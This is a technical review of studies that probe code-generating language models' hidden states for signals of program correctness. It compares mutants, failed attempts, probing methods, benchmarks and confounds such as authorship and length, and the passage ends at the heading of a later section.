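# Whether code-generating language models represent correct code and corrupted code separately

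## What correct, failed and corrupted code are, and how probes read a model

Code-generating language models turn plain-language descriptions into programs. These programs usually read well, but many don't do what the description asked. Running tests can reveal this, but testing many candidates takes time, and much real software has incomplete tests or none. Several research groups have therefore looked inside the model for an earlier sign of whether a program is correct. A language model computes long lists of numbers as it reads or writes a program. A probe is a simple classifier or scoring rule that looks in those numbers for a pattern associated with some property of the text, here whether the program is correct. Most of the studies use open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and single Python functions, so their results are only indirect evidence about larger models and whole codebases.

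Whether models represent correct code and corrupted code separately depends first on what counts as wrong code. The studies define wrong code differently, and one small task can illustrate the differences.

### One task, five contrasts

The task comes from HumanEval, a commonly used set of Python exercises. It is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list of whole numbers, counting positions from zero. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1], the answer is 12. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) shows the benchmark's reference solution beside a language model's failed attempt. The first two programs below come from that paper, with the names changed. The third is a mutant, made by changing one operator in the reference solution.

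```python
# reference solution
def add_odds(numbers):
    return sum([n for i, n in enumerate(numbers) if i % 2 == 0 and n % 2 == 1])

# failed attempt
def add_odds(numbers):
    total = 0
    for position in range(1, len(numbers), 2):
        if numbers[position] % 2 != 0:
            total += numbers[position]
    return total

# mutant
def add_odds(numbers):
    return sum([n for i, n in enumerate(numbers) if i % 2 != 0 and n % 2 == 1])
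```

Both wrong programs make the same mistake of adding up the odd numbers at odd positions, and both return 1 for the list above. As text, they have little in common. The mutant differs from the reference solution by one character, while the failed attempt uses a loop with a running total, different variable names and a different check for oddness. CodeLlama 7B, one of the models Ribeiro and Devanbu tested, gave the failed attempt, in its original wording, a higher probability than the reference solution. Errors like this are a reason to examine more than a model's output probabilities.

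Fitting a probe requires choosing which wrong programs to compare with which correct ones. Ribeiro and Devanbu pair reference solutions with failed attempts. The failed attempts contain mistakes that models really make, but the paired programs also differ in other ways, including authorship, since a person usually wrote the reference solution and a model wrote the attempt. Another option is to pair passing and failing attempts by the same model at the same task. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which write a program by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. This pairing removes the difference in authorship but excludes every task that the model always solves or never solves.

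Mutants remove nearly all the incidental differences. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) make mutants with 20 editing rules and keep only those that fail the tests. They concede that the rules check types but not whether a developer or a model would plausibly make such a mistake.

Code can also be broken, meaning that Python will not run it at all, as when the reference solution is missing its closing bracket. A probe that separates runnable from broken code may carry no information about the task, because spotting a missing bracket doesn't require knowing what the function is for. Broken code is not always easy to tell apart from corrupted code, though. A mutant that subtracts one string from another has valid syntax but crashes with a type error as soon as it runs. It fails the tests just as code with a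 logical fault does, which is why Ribeiro and colleagues prevent such edits.

Finally, a probe can read a model's hidden states before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) does this to compare prompts that a model goes on to solve at its first attempt with prompts that it goes on to fail. Anything such a probe finds must be about the task and how likely the model is to solve it.

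### Two readings of the question

A claim that a model represents correct and corrupted code separately may mean only that the model's activations differ enough between the two for a probe to tell them apart. The probe's accuracy on programs outside its training data shows whether this is true. In a stronger sense, the claim may mean that the model represents corruption as a property of its own, not just as a lack of correctness.

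A model could represent correctness and corruption as opposite ends of one scale or as two separate scales. With two scales, the failed attempt above could score low on both, since it is a tidy, fluent program that solves a slightly different problem, while the mutant could score low on correctness and high on corruption. A probe that tells reference solutions from mutants 90% of the time would be consistent with either possibility, because that experiment doesn't measure where failed attempts fall. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires evidence from transfer, in which researchers fit a probe on one contrast and test it on another, or from steering, in which they push the model's internal state one way or the other while it generates code.

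### Hidden states and where to read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector h of fixed length. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model in Di Cicco's study, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so a program of 100 tokens produces 3,600 vectors. A probe normally uses one vector per program, from one layer, which the researcher has to choose.

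In most of these models, a token's hidden state can depend only on the text up to that point. The state at the last token can therefore reflect the whole program, while a state in the middle of the first line can't reflect a fault on the last line. Probes usually read either the state at the last token or the average over all the program's tokens. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, mainly read the state at the end of a separate prompt that shows the model a task and a program and asks whether the program is correct, yes or no. Di Cicco reads the state at the last token of the task description.

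The text around the program also matters. Ribeiro and Devanbu fit their directions on prompts that contain just the task and the code, then test them on prompts that tell the model to consider the amount of correctness in the code. Ribeiro and colleagues varied all of these choices across four models and found that the read-out location that works better on one benchmark works worse on another. The statement "the model represents correctness" is therefore a claim about a particular layer, location and prompt.

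### From hidden states to a score

The simplest probe is the mean-difference direction. It takes the average hidden state of the correct programs at some layer and subtracts the average of the incorrect ones:

v = mean(h | correct) − mean(h | incorrect)

A new program x then gets a score according to how far its hidden state points along v:

s(x) = h(x) · v / |v|

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing by the length of v changes the scale of the scores but not the ranking of programs. The scores let us compare programs, but classifying a program as right or wrong also requires a threshold.

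Principal component analysis (PCA) works from pairs. For each pair i it computes the difference dᵢ = h(correct) − h(incorrect), subtracts the mean difference d̄ from all of them, and looks for the unit vector along which the remainders vary most, that is, the v that maximises

Σᵢ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²

PCA cannot distinguish v from −v, so a majority vote over labelled examples chooses the sign that gives correct programs the higher score in most cases. If every difference runs from incorrect to correct, d̄ is the mean-difference direction, and subtracting it during centring removes whatever all the pairs share. If the order within pairs is random, d̄ is close to zero and centring removes little. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, PCA keeps only the dominant axis of variation, so it loses correctness when length or formatting varies more. They add that the mean difference loses nothing but blends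 correctness with every other property that differs on average between the two groups.

A logistic probe learns a weight for each entry of the hidden state and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Fitting chooses the w and b that make the programs' labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Di Cicco first rescales every entry, then compresses the vectors to the components that carry 95% of their variance. This is a sensible precaution because each task has 2,560 numbers and there are only 444 tasks. Unlike the mean difference, a logistic probe gives weight to a property only to the extent that it helps sort the labelled programs.

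A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without correctness labels, that converts a hidden state into a very long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero entries. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in hidden-state space, and researchers search afterwards for features that are active mostly on correct programs or mostly on incorrect ones. Finding both kinds does not by itself show that correctness and corruption are separate, because entries in the usual design cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features even for the two ends of a single scale.

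### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, the first recording whether a program does what was asked and the second its length. In this invented data, the correct programs happen to be longer. They average (1, 4), and the incorrect ones average (0, 1). The mean difference is (1, 3).

This direction appears to work very well on the data that produced it. The average correct program scores 1×1 + 4×3 = 13 and the average incorrect one scores 3 (leaving out the division by |v|, which does not affect the order). But a short correct program at (1, 0) scores 1, while a long incorrect one at (0, 4) scores 12. The probe scores the incorrect program much higher because three quarters of the direction's weight is on length.

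PCA can do worse. Suppose three pairs have the differences (1, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 5), whose mean is again (1, 3). Centring leaves (0, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 2), so the direction of greatest variation is (0, 1), which is only length. With many such pairs, and the order of subtraction within each chosen at random, the first component would be near (1, 3.8), which is still mostly length. A logistic probe would avoid this problem if its training data contained enough short correct programs and long wrong ones. If correct programs were always longer, nothing in the data would lead the probe to separate correctness from length.

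Using mutants as the wrong programs is an attempt to fix the data rather than the method. A mutant is about as long as its original, so the wrong programs now average (0, 4), the mean difference is (1, 0), and the short correct program scores higher than the long wrong one. But mutation can also make code look odd, which adds a new difference between the two groups. If the hidden state has a third entry for how odd the code looks, and correct programs average (1, 4, 0) while mutants average (0, 4, 3), the mean difference becomes (1, 0, −3). A correct program in an unusual style, at (1, 4, 1), then scores −2, which is lower than the score of 0 for a fluent failed attempt at (0, 4, 0). Whether real models have anything like this third entry is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about corrupted code depends on the answer.

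### Benchmarks and metrics

Nearly all the programs come from four collections of tasks. HumanEval has 164 self-contained problems, about as hard as job interview questions. MBPP consists of short beginner exercises, and the studies mostly use MBPP+, a version with 378 of them. BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical tasks that call libraries such as numpy and pandas. LiveCodeBench collects algorithmic puzzles from programming contests, graded easy, medium or hard.

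In all of them, "correct" means that the program passes the task's tests. Ribeiro and Devanbu count an average of 7.8 tests per task in HumanEval and 5.6 in BigCodeBench, and they assume that the reference solutions are correct. Some programs labelled "correct" will therefore contain faults that no test triggers.

| Metric | What it measures | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | How often the correct program of a pair gets the higher score | 50% |
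| Selection accuracy | How often the correct program scores highest among four candidates | 25% |
| AUC | Probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | 0.5 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged programs that belong to the class sought) and recall (the share of that class that gets flagged) | Depends on how common the class is |

To measure selection accuracy, Ribeiro and Devanbu built sets of one reference solution and three failed attempts. From BigCodeBench they kept the 457 tasks that Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had all failed, and from HumanEval the 151 tasks on which three small models had together produced at least three failures. Picking at random should score 25% in theory, and in their runs it scored 27.5% on BigCodeBench and about 30% on HumanEval. These differences are within the range of luck. Over the 367 BigCodeBench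 tasks in a test split, a random picker's score has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so results in the high twenties should count as chance.

A probe's AUC depends on which programs are compared. A pooled AUC compares programs across all tasks, so a probe can score well by recognising easy tasks, whereas a within-problem AUC compares only candidates for the same task. Campos and colleagues report that a probe on Qwen3-Coder-30B, reading the last token of the prompt before any code existed, reached a pooled AUC of 0.891 but a within-problem AUC of 0.514. Candidates for the same task share a prompt, so the probe could not tell them apart, yet its pooled AUC was as high as any in the study's comparison of read-out locations.

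F1 takes the most care to interpret because it depends on the share of programs that are faulty. A detector that flags every program scores 0.67 when half of them are faulty and 0.18 when one in ten is, so readers can't judge an F1 of 0.65 without knowing that share.

### Why a high score is weak evidence

A probe may succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how to measure this on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the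 real task, but the network was much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

Control tasks do not carry over to programs unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observes that they suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences, and a program is longer than a sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises the more basic objection that the best possible model for a control task only memorises, so the control may be trivial and unlike any real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes on the successive steps of a model's reasoning. Its controls shuffle the real labels within groups, which preserves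 how success varies by position and destroys everything else. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat these controls by an average AUC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For code, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels among the candidates for each task.

The easiest thing for a code probe to memorise is the task. If candidates for the same task appear in both the training and test data, a probe can score better by having learned that the model tends to fail on that task. Campos et al. and Miglani et al. keep all the candidates for a task on the same side of the split, and Di Cicco uses one attempt per task. Ribeiro and Devanbu fit on 30 programs from 15 HumanEval tasks. When hidden states have thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly match almost any assignment of labels to 30 points, so accuracy on the fitting data is uninformative.

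Choosing the layer can also inflate results, though less obviously. With some thirty layers to try, the one that scores best on the test data leads partly by luck, so its score overstates how well the method would do on new programs. For the model OpenCoder on HumanEval, Ribeiro and Devanbu report 44.0% selection accuracy at the layer they chose on separate validation data and 56.5% at the layer that turned out best on the test data. Of the eight gaps for directions fitted and tested on the same benchmark, this was the largest, and five were under 7 points. When they fitted on MBPP+ and tested on HumanEval, the gap for Qwen2.5-Coder was 26 points (39.6% against 65.6%). Di Cicco avoids the problem with nested cross-validation, which picks the layer inside each training portion and uses the test portion only once. Miglani and colleagues say that they report the maximum over layers from the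 same scores they used to find it, so their AUCs are probably somewhat too high.

A probe can also pick up incidental properties, such as length in the worked example. In Di Cicco's data, the number of tokens in the prompt alone predicts success with an AUC of 0.657. Every probe result should be reported alongside baselines of this kind. Belinkov reports that other researchers advocate a comparison with probes on a randomised version of the network, and have found that a classifier can recover significant information even from random features.

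Even with better controls, a probe can show only that information is present in the hidden state, not whether the model uses it, because the probe is a separate classifier that researchers fit after the model is trained. Belinkov regards this missing link to the model's behaviour as a main limitation of probing. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, similarly notes that an outside classifier may recover an answer from a state that the model's remaining layers cannot decode. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention such as steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states during generation. A steering experiment needs to measure both how many programs it repairs and its break rate, the share of initially correct outputs that the intervention makes wrong.

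## The case that models carry a signal of correctness

A language model can show doubt about a program by assigning it a low probability or by answering "no" when asked whether it is right, but neither sign is reliable. On the view set out here, a model reading a faulty program often computes a more reliable internal signal that the program does not do what the task asked, even when its token probabilities and stated confidence suggest that it does. Training rewards a model for predicting the code people write, which includes plenty of faulty code, so a model could register a fault and still give the faulty line the highest probability.

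### Early evidence from program states

The early experiments concerned what a program does rather than whether it is correct. *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) reports an experiment on a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Researchers trained it to predict the next token in a collection of programs, each accompanied by examples of its inputs and outputs. They then gave the model new examples and fitted a linear probe to its hidden states while it completed a program. The probe recovered simplified descriptions of the program's current and later states, where a state is the situation the program has reached at a given point in its run. The probe's accuracy also correlated strongly with the model's ability to write programs that matched the examples.

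A probe might itself learn what each command means and work out the state from the words. To test this, the researchers changed what the commands mean but kept the vocabulary and grammar the same. If the probe were doing all the interpreting, it should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. This test avoids the objection that a control task with random labels is too unlike a real task, because the altered language is as orderly as the original.

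Tracking a program's state isn't enough to judge whether the program is correct, though. A model could follow the running total in a loop without error and still carry no signal that the task called for even positions rather than odd ones. Correctness is a relation between the program and the request, and the later studies look for a signal of that relation in general-purpose code models.

### Choosing the correct program among four

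Ribeiro and Devanbu, with Claudio Spiess and Sarah Nadi, adapted representation engineering, a method others had used to find a direction for truthfulness in answers to ordinary questions. They applied it to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: the general model Mistral and the code models Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and OpenCoder.

The researchers build pairs of prompts that contain the same task, one followed by the reference solution and the other by a failed attempt. The model reads each prompt without generating anything, and the researchers store the last token's hidden state at every layer. PCA on the differences between paired states then gives one direction per layer. The researchers use the layer whose direction most often puts the correct program ahead on a separate set of validation tasks. For testing, they put each of four candidate programs in its own prompt and select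 the one whose hidden state lies furthest along the direction.

On BigCodeBench, each of ten rounds used 46 tasks for fitting, 46 for choosing the layer and 367 for testing. HumanEval is smaller, so its rounds used 15, 15 and 121 tasks.

The researchers compared the direction with two kinds of output. The first was the average log-likelihood of a program c with m tokens,

L(c) = (1/m) Σₜ log p(cₜ | task, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

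where dividing by m stops short programs from winning just because they are short. The second was stated confidence. In one version the model rated the program's correctness on seven levels from "very low" to "very high", and in the other it answered true or false. The table gives the better of the two versions for each model.

| Selection accuracy (%) | Likelihood | Stated confidence | Direction from same benchmark | Direction from MBPP+ | Direction from synthetic tasks |
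|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench: Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 33.0 |
| BigCodeBench: Qwen | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 40.2 | 12.2 |
| BigCodeBench: CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 | 25.8 | 22.2 |
| BigCodeBench: OpenCoder | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| HumanEval: Mistral | 21.3 | 40.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 38.1 |
| HumanEval: Qwen | 36.8 | 7.0 | 60.7 | 39.6 | 63.0 |
| HumanEval: CodeLlama | 21.3 | 28.9 | 41.4 | 32.2 | 25.5 |
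| HumanEval: OpenCoder | 36.5 | 31.0 | 44.0 | 35.1 | 47.8 |

When the fitting and test tasks came from the same benchmark, the direction beat every alternative for every model. It found the correct program 50 to 56% of the time on BigCodeBench and 41 to 61% on HumanEval, compared with about 25% by chance on both. All eight gains over the baselines were statistically significant. The results depended on which tasks were used for fitting. Mistral's accuracy on BigCodeBench had a standard deviation of 10.6 points across the ten rounds.

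The last two columns show results for directions fitted on data from outside HumanEval. Each MBPP+ pair consists of a reference solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. For the synthetic set, a Llama model with 11 billion parameters wrote 20 small tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and each fit used only five of these tasks. Most of the outside fits scored above chance, and two of the synthetic fits scored higher than the fit on HumanEval.

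Qwen's synthetic results are harder to explain. The same fitting data gave 63% on HumanEval but 12% on BigCodeBench, which is more than five standard deviations below the chance level of about 25%. The direction favoured incorrect programs on BigCodeBench, so it must have tracked some other property that correlates positively with correctness on HumanEval and negatively on BigCodeBench.

### Correctness or authorship

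In all of these tests, the correct option was the benchmark's own reference solution and the three wrong ones were written by language models. A direction could therefore do well by separating the benchmark's code from model-written code, even if it carried no information about correctness. This is an inference from the design and the numbers, and Ribeiro and Devanbu do not report it.

The likelihood column lends it some support. On BigCodeBench, the models gave the reference solution the highest probability only about 5% of the time, far below chance. The reference programs must therefore differ from the failed attempts in ways that strongly affect the models' probabilities, and a rule that picked the *least* likely program might also do well. Ribeiro and Devanbu report only how often the reference came first, so the size of this effect is unknown. Similarly, Qwen's stated confidence on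 HumanEval picked the reference 7% of the time, while a rating unrelated to correctness should pick it about 25% of the time.

The low likelihoods have another explanation, however. The BigCodeBench test contains only tasks that all three models supplying the wrong programs had failed. On such tasks, the program a language model is most likely to write is wrong, and a smaller model with similar tendencies would assign higher likelihood to the same wrong programs regardless of who wrote the right one. On HumanEval, where the failures came from small models sampled many times, likelihood scored between 21 and 37%, not far from chance.

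The synthetic fits partly test whether authorship explains the results, because one model wrote both programs in every pair, so the directions couldn't have learned a difference in authorship. On HumanEval, they still found the reference 63% of the time with Qwen and 48% with OpenCoder, so authorship can't explain everything. On BigCodeBench, they did much worse than directions fitted on BigCodeBench itself, as expected if part of the higher scores came from authorship. A direct test would replace the reference solution with a passing program from one of the models that wrote the failures.

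### Ranking a model's own programs

The second experiment in the same paper comes close to that test. Each model wrote ten programs for each test task, and the direction ranked them. Because the same model wrote all ten, a preference for the benchmark's style should not help with the ranking.

The main comparison was with RankEF, a trained ranker. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Sifting through the Chaff*, built it from CodeT5+, a code model with 770 million parameters. They sampled 100 programs for each training problem in APPS, a collection of contest and practice problems, and ran them all. The ranker then learned two jobs at once. It sorted programs into correct ones, ones that give wrong output and ones that fail to run, and it wrote out what had gone wrong, such as the line and type of the error. The training loss combined the two:

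loss = (1 − λ) · loss(sorting) + λ · loss(explaining), with λ = 0.9

When ranking programs, RankEF takes only the task and the program as input. It does not run the code or have access to the hidden states of the model that wrote it, so it is a good baseline for how much the text alone reveals about correctness.

Ribeiro and Devanbu trained one RankEF ranker on CodeT5+'s programs and used it as a baseline for all four models. Sun and colleagues had considered it vital to train a separate ranker for each model, because models make different kinds of errors, so the baseline may be somewhat weaker than it could have been. However, Ribeiro and Devanbu's version scored slightly higher on CodeLlama's programs than the original had.

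The next table shows how often the top-ranked program passed the tests.

| Top-ranked program correct (%) | Random | Likelihood | RankEF | Direction from same benchmark | Direction from MBPP+ | Direction from synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench: Mistral | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| BigCodeBench: Qwen | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| BigCodeBench: CodeLlama | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
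| BigCodeBench: OpenCoder | 7.6 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| HumanEval: Mistral | 38.0 | 33.9 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 35.5 | 41.3 |
| HumanEval: Qwen | 64.5 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 28.1 | 85.1 |
| HumanEval: CodeLlama | 35.5 | 39.7 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 30.6 | 31.4 |
| HumanEval: OpenCoder | 76.9 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 80.2 |

The direction fitted on BigCodeBench, which had found the reference solution more than half the time, did worse than random choice for all four models. Over the 1,468 combinations of model and task, the percentages imply 51 correct first choices for the direction and 68 for random choice. If the direction were no better or worse than chance, it would still do worse than random choice for all four models one time in sixteen. But an advantage as large as the one in the first experiment should have been visible even with counts this small.

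Results on HumanEval were mixed. The direction fitted on that benchmark did much better than random choice for Qwen, slightly better for Mistral, no differently for CodeLlama, and much worse for OpenCoder. The MBPP+ direction did worse than random choice for all four models. With Qwen, its first choice was right 28% of the time, compared with 64% for random choice, so this direction also pointed towards the wrong programs.

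Synthetic fits did best overall. Their first choices were right 81 times on BigCodeBench, against 79 for RankEF and 68 for random choice, and 288 times out of 484 on HumanEval, against 278 for plain likelihood, 274 for RankEF and 260 for random choice. On BigCodeBench, the direction fitted across authors did well when authorship separated the candidates and poorly when it did not, while the direction fitted within one author did the opposite, as expected under the authorship reading. The HumanEval results fit that reading less well, because the direction fitted there also contrasts references with model-written code but still ranked Qwen's programs very well.

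Ribeiro and Devanbu explain the reversal differently. They suggest that a model's internal signal may line up more consistently with correctness when the model has written all the candidates itself, which would let a direction from other tasks carry over. They also stress that the score is relative, so it can rank several candidates for one task but cannot label a single program right or wrong. Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why the BigCodeBench direction did worse on BigCodeBench than directions fitted elsewhere. Ribeiro and Devanbu acknowledge that the two experiments may differ partly because their candidates came from different sources, and that few of the ranking comparisons were statistically significant.

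### What extra attempts contribute

Much of the paper's case for ranking rests on the top few programs rather than the first. Its measure is the share of tasks with at least one passing program among the top k. This share rises with k under any ranking, including a random one. If c of the ten programs for a task pass, then drawing k of them at random finds a passing one with probability

1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k)

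where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two passing programs, the probability is 20% for one draw and 78% for five.

For Mistral on HumanEval, the paper compares 64.5% for the direction's top five programs with 34.7% for a single attempt, a gain of 29.8 points. More than half of that gain comes from having five attempts. At least one of the ten programs passed on 67.8% of tasks, while one random draw from the ten passed on 38.0%. Each extra random draw adds less than the one before, so five draws must cover at least four ninths of the distance between those two figures, which gives at least 51%. Ribeiro and Devanbu report that the direction stayed ahead of all the alternatives for Mistral, including RankEF, whose top five reached 59.5%.

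The summary figures for BigCodeBench allow a fairer comparison. The strongest version of the direction improved on a single attempt by 51.1% on average, compared with 32.5% for random selection. Taken at face value, ranking found a passing program about 14% more often than random selection did with the same number of attempts. Qwen's BigCodeBench direction did worse than random choice when only the top-ranked program counted, but it beat RankEF when the top two counted, by 10.1% to 6.8%, and reached 16.9% for the top five.

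Sun and colleagues compared their ranker, RankEF, with random choice at every number of attempts they tested. On HumanEval programs written by CodeLlama 7B, RankEF's first choice was right 30.5% of the time, against 25.0% for random choice. For the top five choices, the figures were 51.3% and 48.2%, so RankEF's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew.

Ribeiro and Devanbu also sampled the single attempt in their comparison at a lower temperature than the ten candidates. A low temperature keeps a model close to its most probable output, while a high one makes the candidates more varied but tends to produce more failures. On BigCodeBench, OpenCoder solved 11.4% of the tasks with the single attempt and 8.4% with the candidate that the best direction ranked first. For Qwen the figures were 7.4% and 7.1%. On HumanEval, the top-ranked candidate did better than the single attempt for Mistral,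 slightly better for OpenCoder, equally well for Qwen and worse for CodeLlama. Someone who wants just one program would often gain nothing by generating ten and ranking them this way.

The direction is much faster to set up than the trained ranker. Fitting it took 3.75 seconds on average, while reproducing RankEF took 162 hours on GPUs and another 10 on CPUs. This speed would be a practical advantage even if the two rankers were equally good, and it suggests that whatever the direction uses is already prominent in the hidden states.

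### Classifiers trained on a model's own successes and failures

Another way to remove differences in authorship is to train on passing and failing programs from the same model. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called OPENIA. Five models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters each wrote ten programs per task. OPENIA passes the last layer's hidden state at the last generated token to a small neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, which labels the program correct or incorrect. Unlike the direction, it judges each program separately and needs thousands of labelled examples.

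The first test trained the network on 90% of a benchmark's tasks and tested it on the remaining 10%, so no task appeared in both sets. Accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.64 to 0.75 for classifiers built on CodeBERT and CodeT5+, two models that turn code into vectors. These results suggest that the hidden states hold something the finished text does not, but that could be the task description. The two text classifiers received only the code, whereas the hidden state of the last token can also reflect the description, which a classifier can use to estimate how hard the task is. The test sets were also small, with 50 tasks for MBPP and about 16 for HumanEval.

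Bui and colleagues also asked each model whether its own programs were correct. On HumanEval, Magicoder's answers had an accuracy of 0.27, exactly the share of its programs that failed, and the reported precision matches what it would be if the model had answered "incorrect" every time. Code Llama 7B's figures fit the same pattern, while the 13B version's fit a model that always answers "correct". Bui and colleagues attribute the poor results to overconfidence, but that can be true only of the 13B model. An answer that never changes carries no information about whether a program is correct, so a probe with any signal will beat it. This supports the view that hidden states can hold more information than a model's answers reveal, although the answers here are a very weak baseline.

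OPENIA always reads the same layer and token. The same research group later developed AutoProbe, which learns where to look. Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, describe how it works. AutoProbe collects hidden states from regularly spaced layers at four positions: the first and last tokens of the whole response, and the first and last tokens of the code inside it. It gives each state h a weight α,

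α = softmax(h · w + b)

where softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A classifier then receives a combination of the weighted states, and training adjusts w and b together with the classifier.

For the harder test, both groups trained on MBPP and tested on HumanEval. Neither paper reports the baseline accuracy of always giving the more common answer for each model on HumanEval, but it can be calculated from their counts of passing and failing programs.

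| Accuracy on HumanEval | Most common answer | OPENIA | AutoProbe | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Magicoder 7B | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Code Gemma 7B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

OPENIA averages 0.64 over the six models, no better than the constant answer, and AutoProbe averages 0.67. Both score higher than the constant answer for four models and lower for the two that solve the most tasks.

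The comparison is a little unfair because a classifier trained on MBPP has no way to learn how often a model succeeds on HumanEval. It may rank programs sensibly but set the threshold for correctness in the wrong place. The AUC, which needs no threshold, would show whether this happened, but both groups report only accuracy, precision, recall and F1. Bui and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the two benchmarks' different prompts, and in a preliminary experiment, training on a mixture of prompts raised accuracy from 0.68 to 0.72.

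The last column of the table gives results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that classified the programs as correct or incorrect by reading them. Its accuracy of 0.91 to 0.97 shows that the text of these short programs contains nearly all the information needed to judge them. These classifiers recover much less of that information from the smaller models' hidden states, though other classifiers might recover more.

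Longer code made o4-mini less accurate. On DevEval, a set of 1,825 tasks inside existing software projects, o4-mini's accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 and AutoProbe's was 0.76 to 0.87. Most programs for these tasks fail, so answering "incorrect" every time would score 0.75 to 0.88 over the whole benchmark. AutoProbe clearly improved on that baseline only for Magicoder, with 0.81 against 0.76, although Vu and colleagues present its DevEval results as a strength of their method.

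### What the classifiers respond to

One MBPP task asks for a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. Code Llama, DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder all wrote nearly the same wrong program, which checks for a *sum* of two squares. AutoProbe flagged all three programs as incorrect, and OPENIA flagged only Code Llama's.

OPENIA reads the last token of the whole response rather than the last token of the code. The DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder responses ended with a description of when the function returns False, while Code Llama's ended with a remark that additional checks might be needed to ensure the function worked correctly. OPENIA's only correct verdict in this single example was on Code Llama's response, so it may have picked up the doubt stated in the text. A probe on the last code token would have ruled this out.

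The detailed results for Code Llama 7B show that OPENIA detected both crashes and wrong answers. Of 996 failing programs, 825 failed an assertion, which usually means they ran but returned the wrong answer. OPENIA detected these (F1 of 0.82) about as well as programs with type errors (0.83). It did worst on programs that read past the end of a list (0.73), a fault that often depends on the input.

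Both papers also report that their classifiers generalize to programming languages missing from their training data. OPENIA averaged an F1 of 0.75 and AutoProbe 0.80, against 0.68 for CodeT5+. But these experiments used translated versions of HumanEval, so the classifiers had already been trained on attempts at the same tasks in other languages. They could do well on a new language by learning which tasks the model usually fails.

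AutoProbe transferred less well between models. When Vu and colleagues trained it on two models and tested it on a third, its F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.52 for Code Llama, from about 0.78 to 0.68 for Magicoder and from about 0.73 to 0.66 for DeepSeek Coder. All three models have 32 layers and hidden states of the same length, so the drop comes from differences in how each model arranges the information, and any signal of correctness has to be located separately in each one.

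When a method chooses among programs that the same model wrote for the same task, neither authorship nor task difficulty can explain its gains. Bui and colleagues had OPENIA score several such programs and kept the one it scored highest. On held-out tasks from the same benchmark, the share of correct programs rose from 0.63 to 0.67 for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, from 0.51 to 0.57 for Code Llama 7B and from 0.69 to 0.73 for Magicoder. With training on MBPP and testing on HumanEval, the gains were only one or two points. The paper gives Code Llama a starting share of 0.60 in that test, which is puzzling because only 39% of its HumanEval programs passed. At project level, the gains were two or three points. The gains are small, but all nine comparisons showed one.

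## The case that models register broken code rather than correct code

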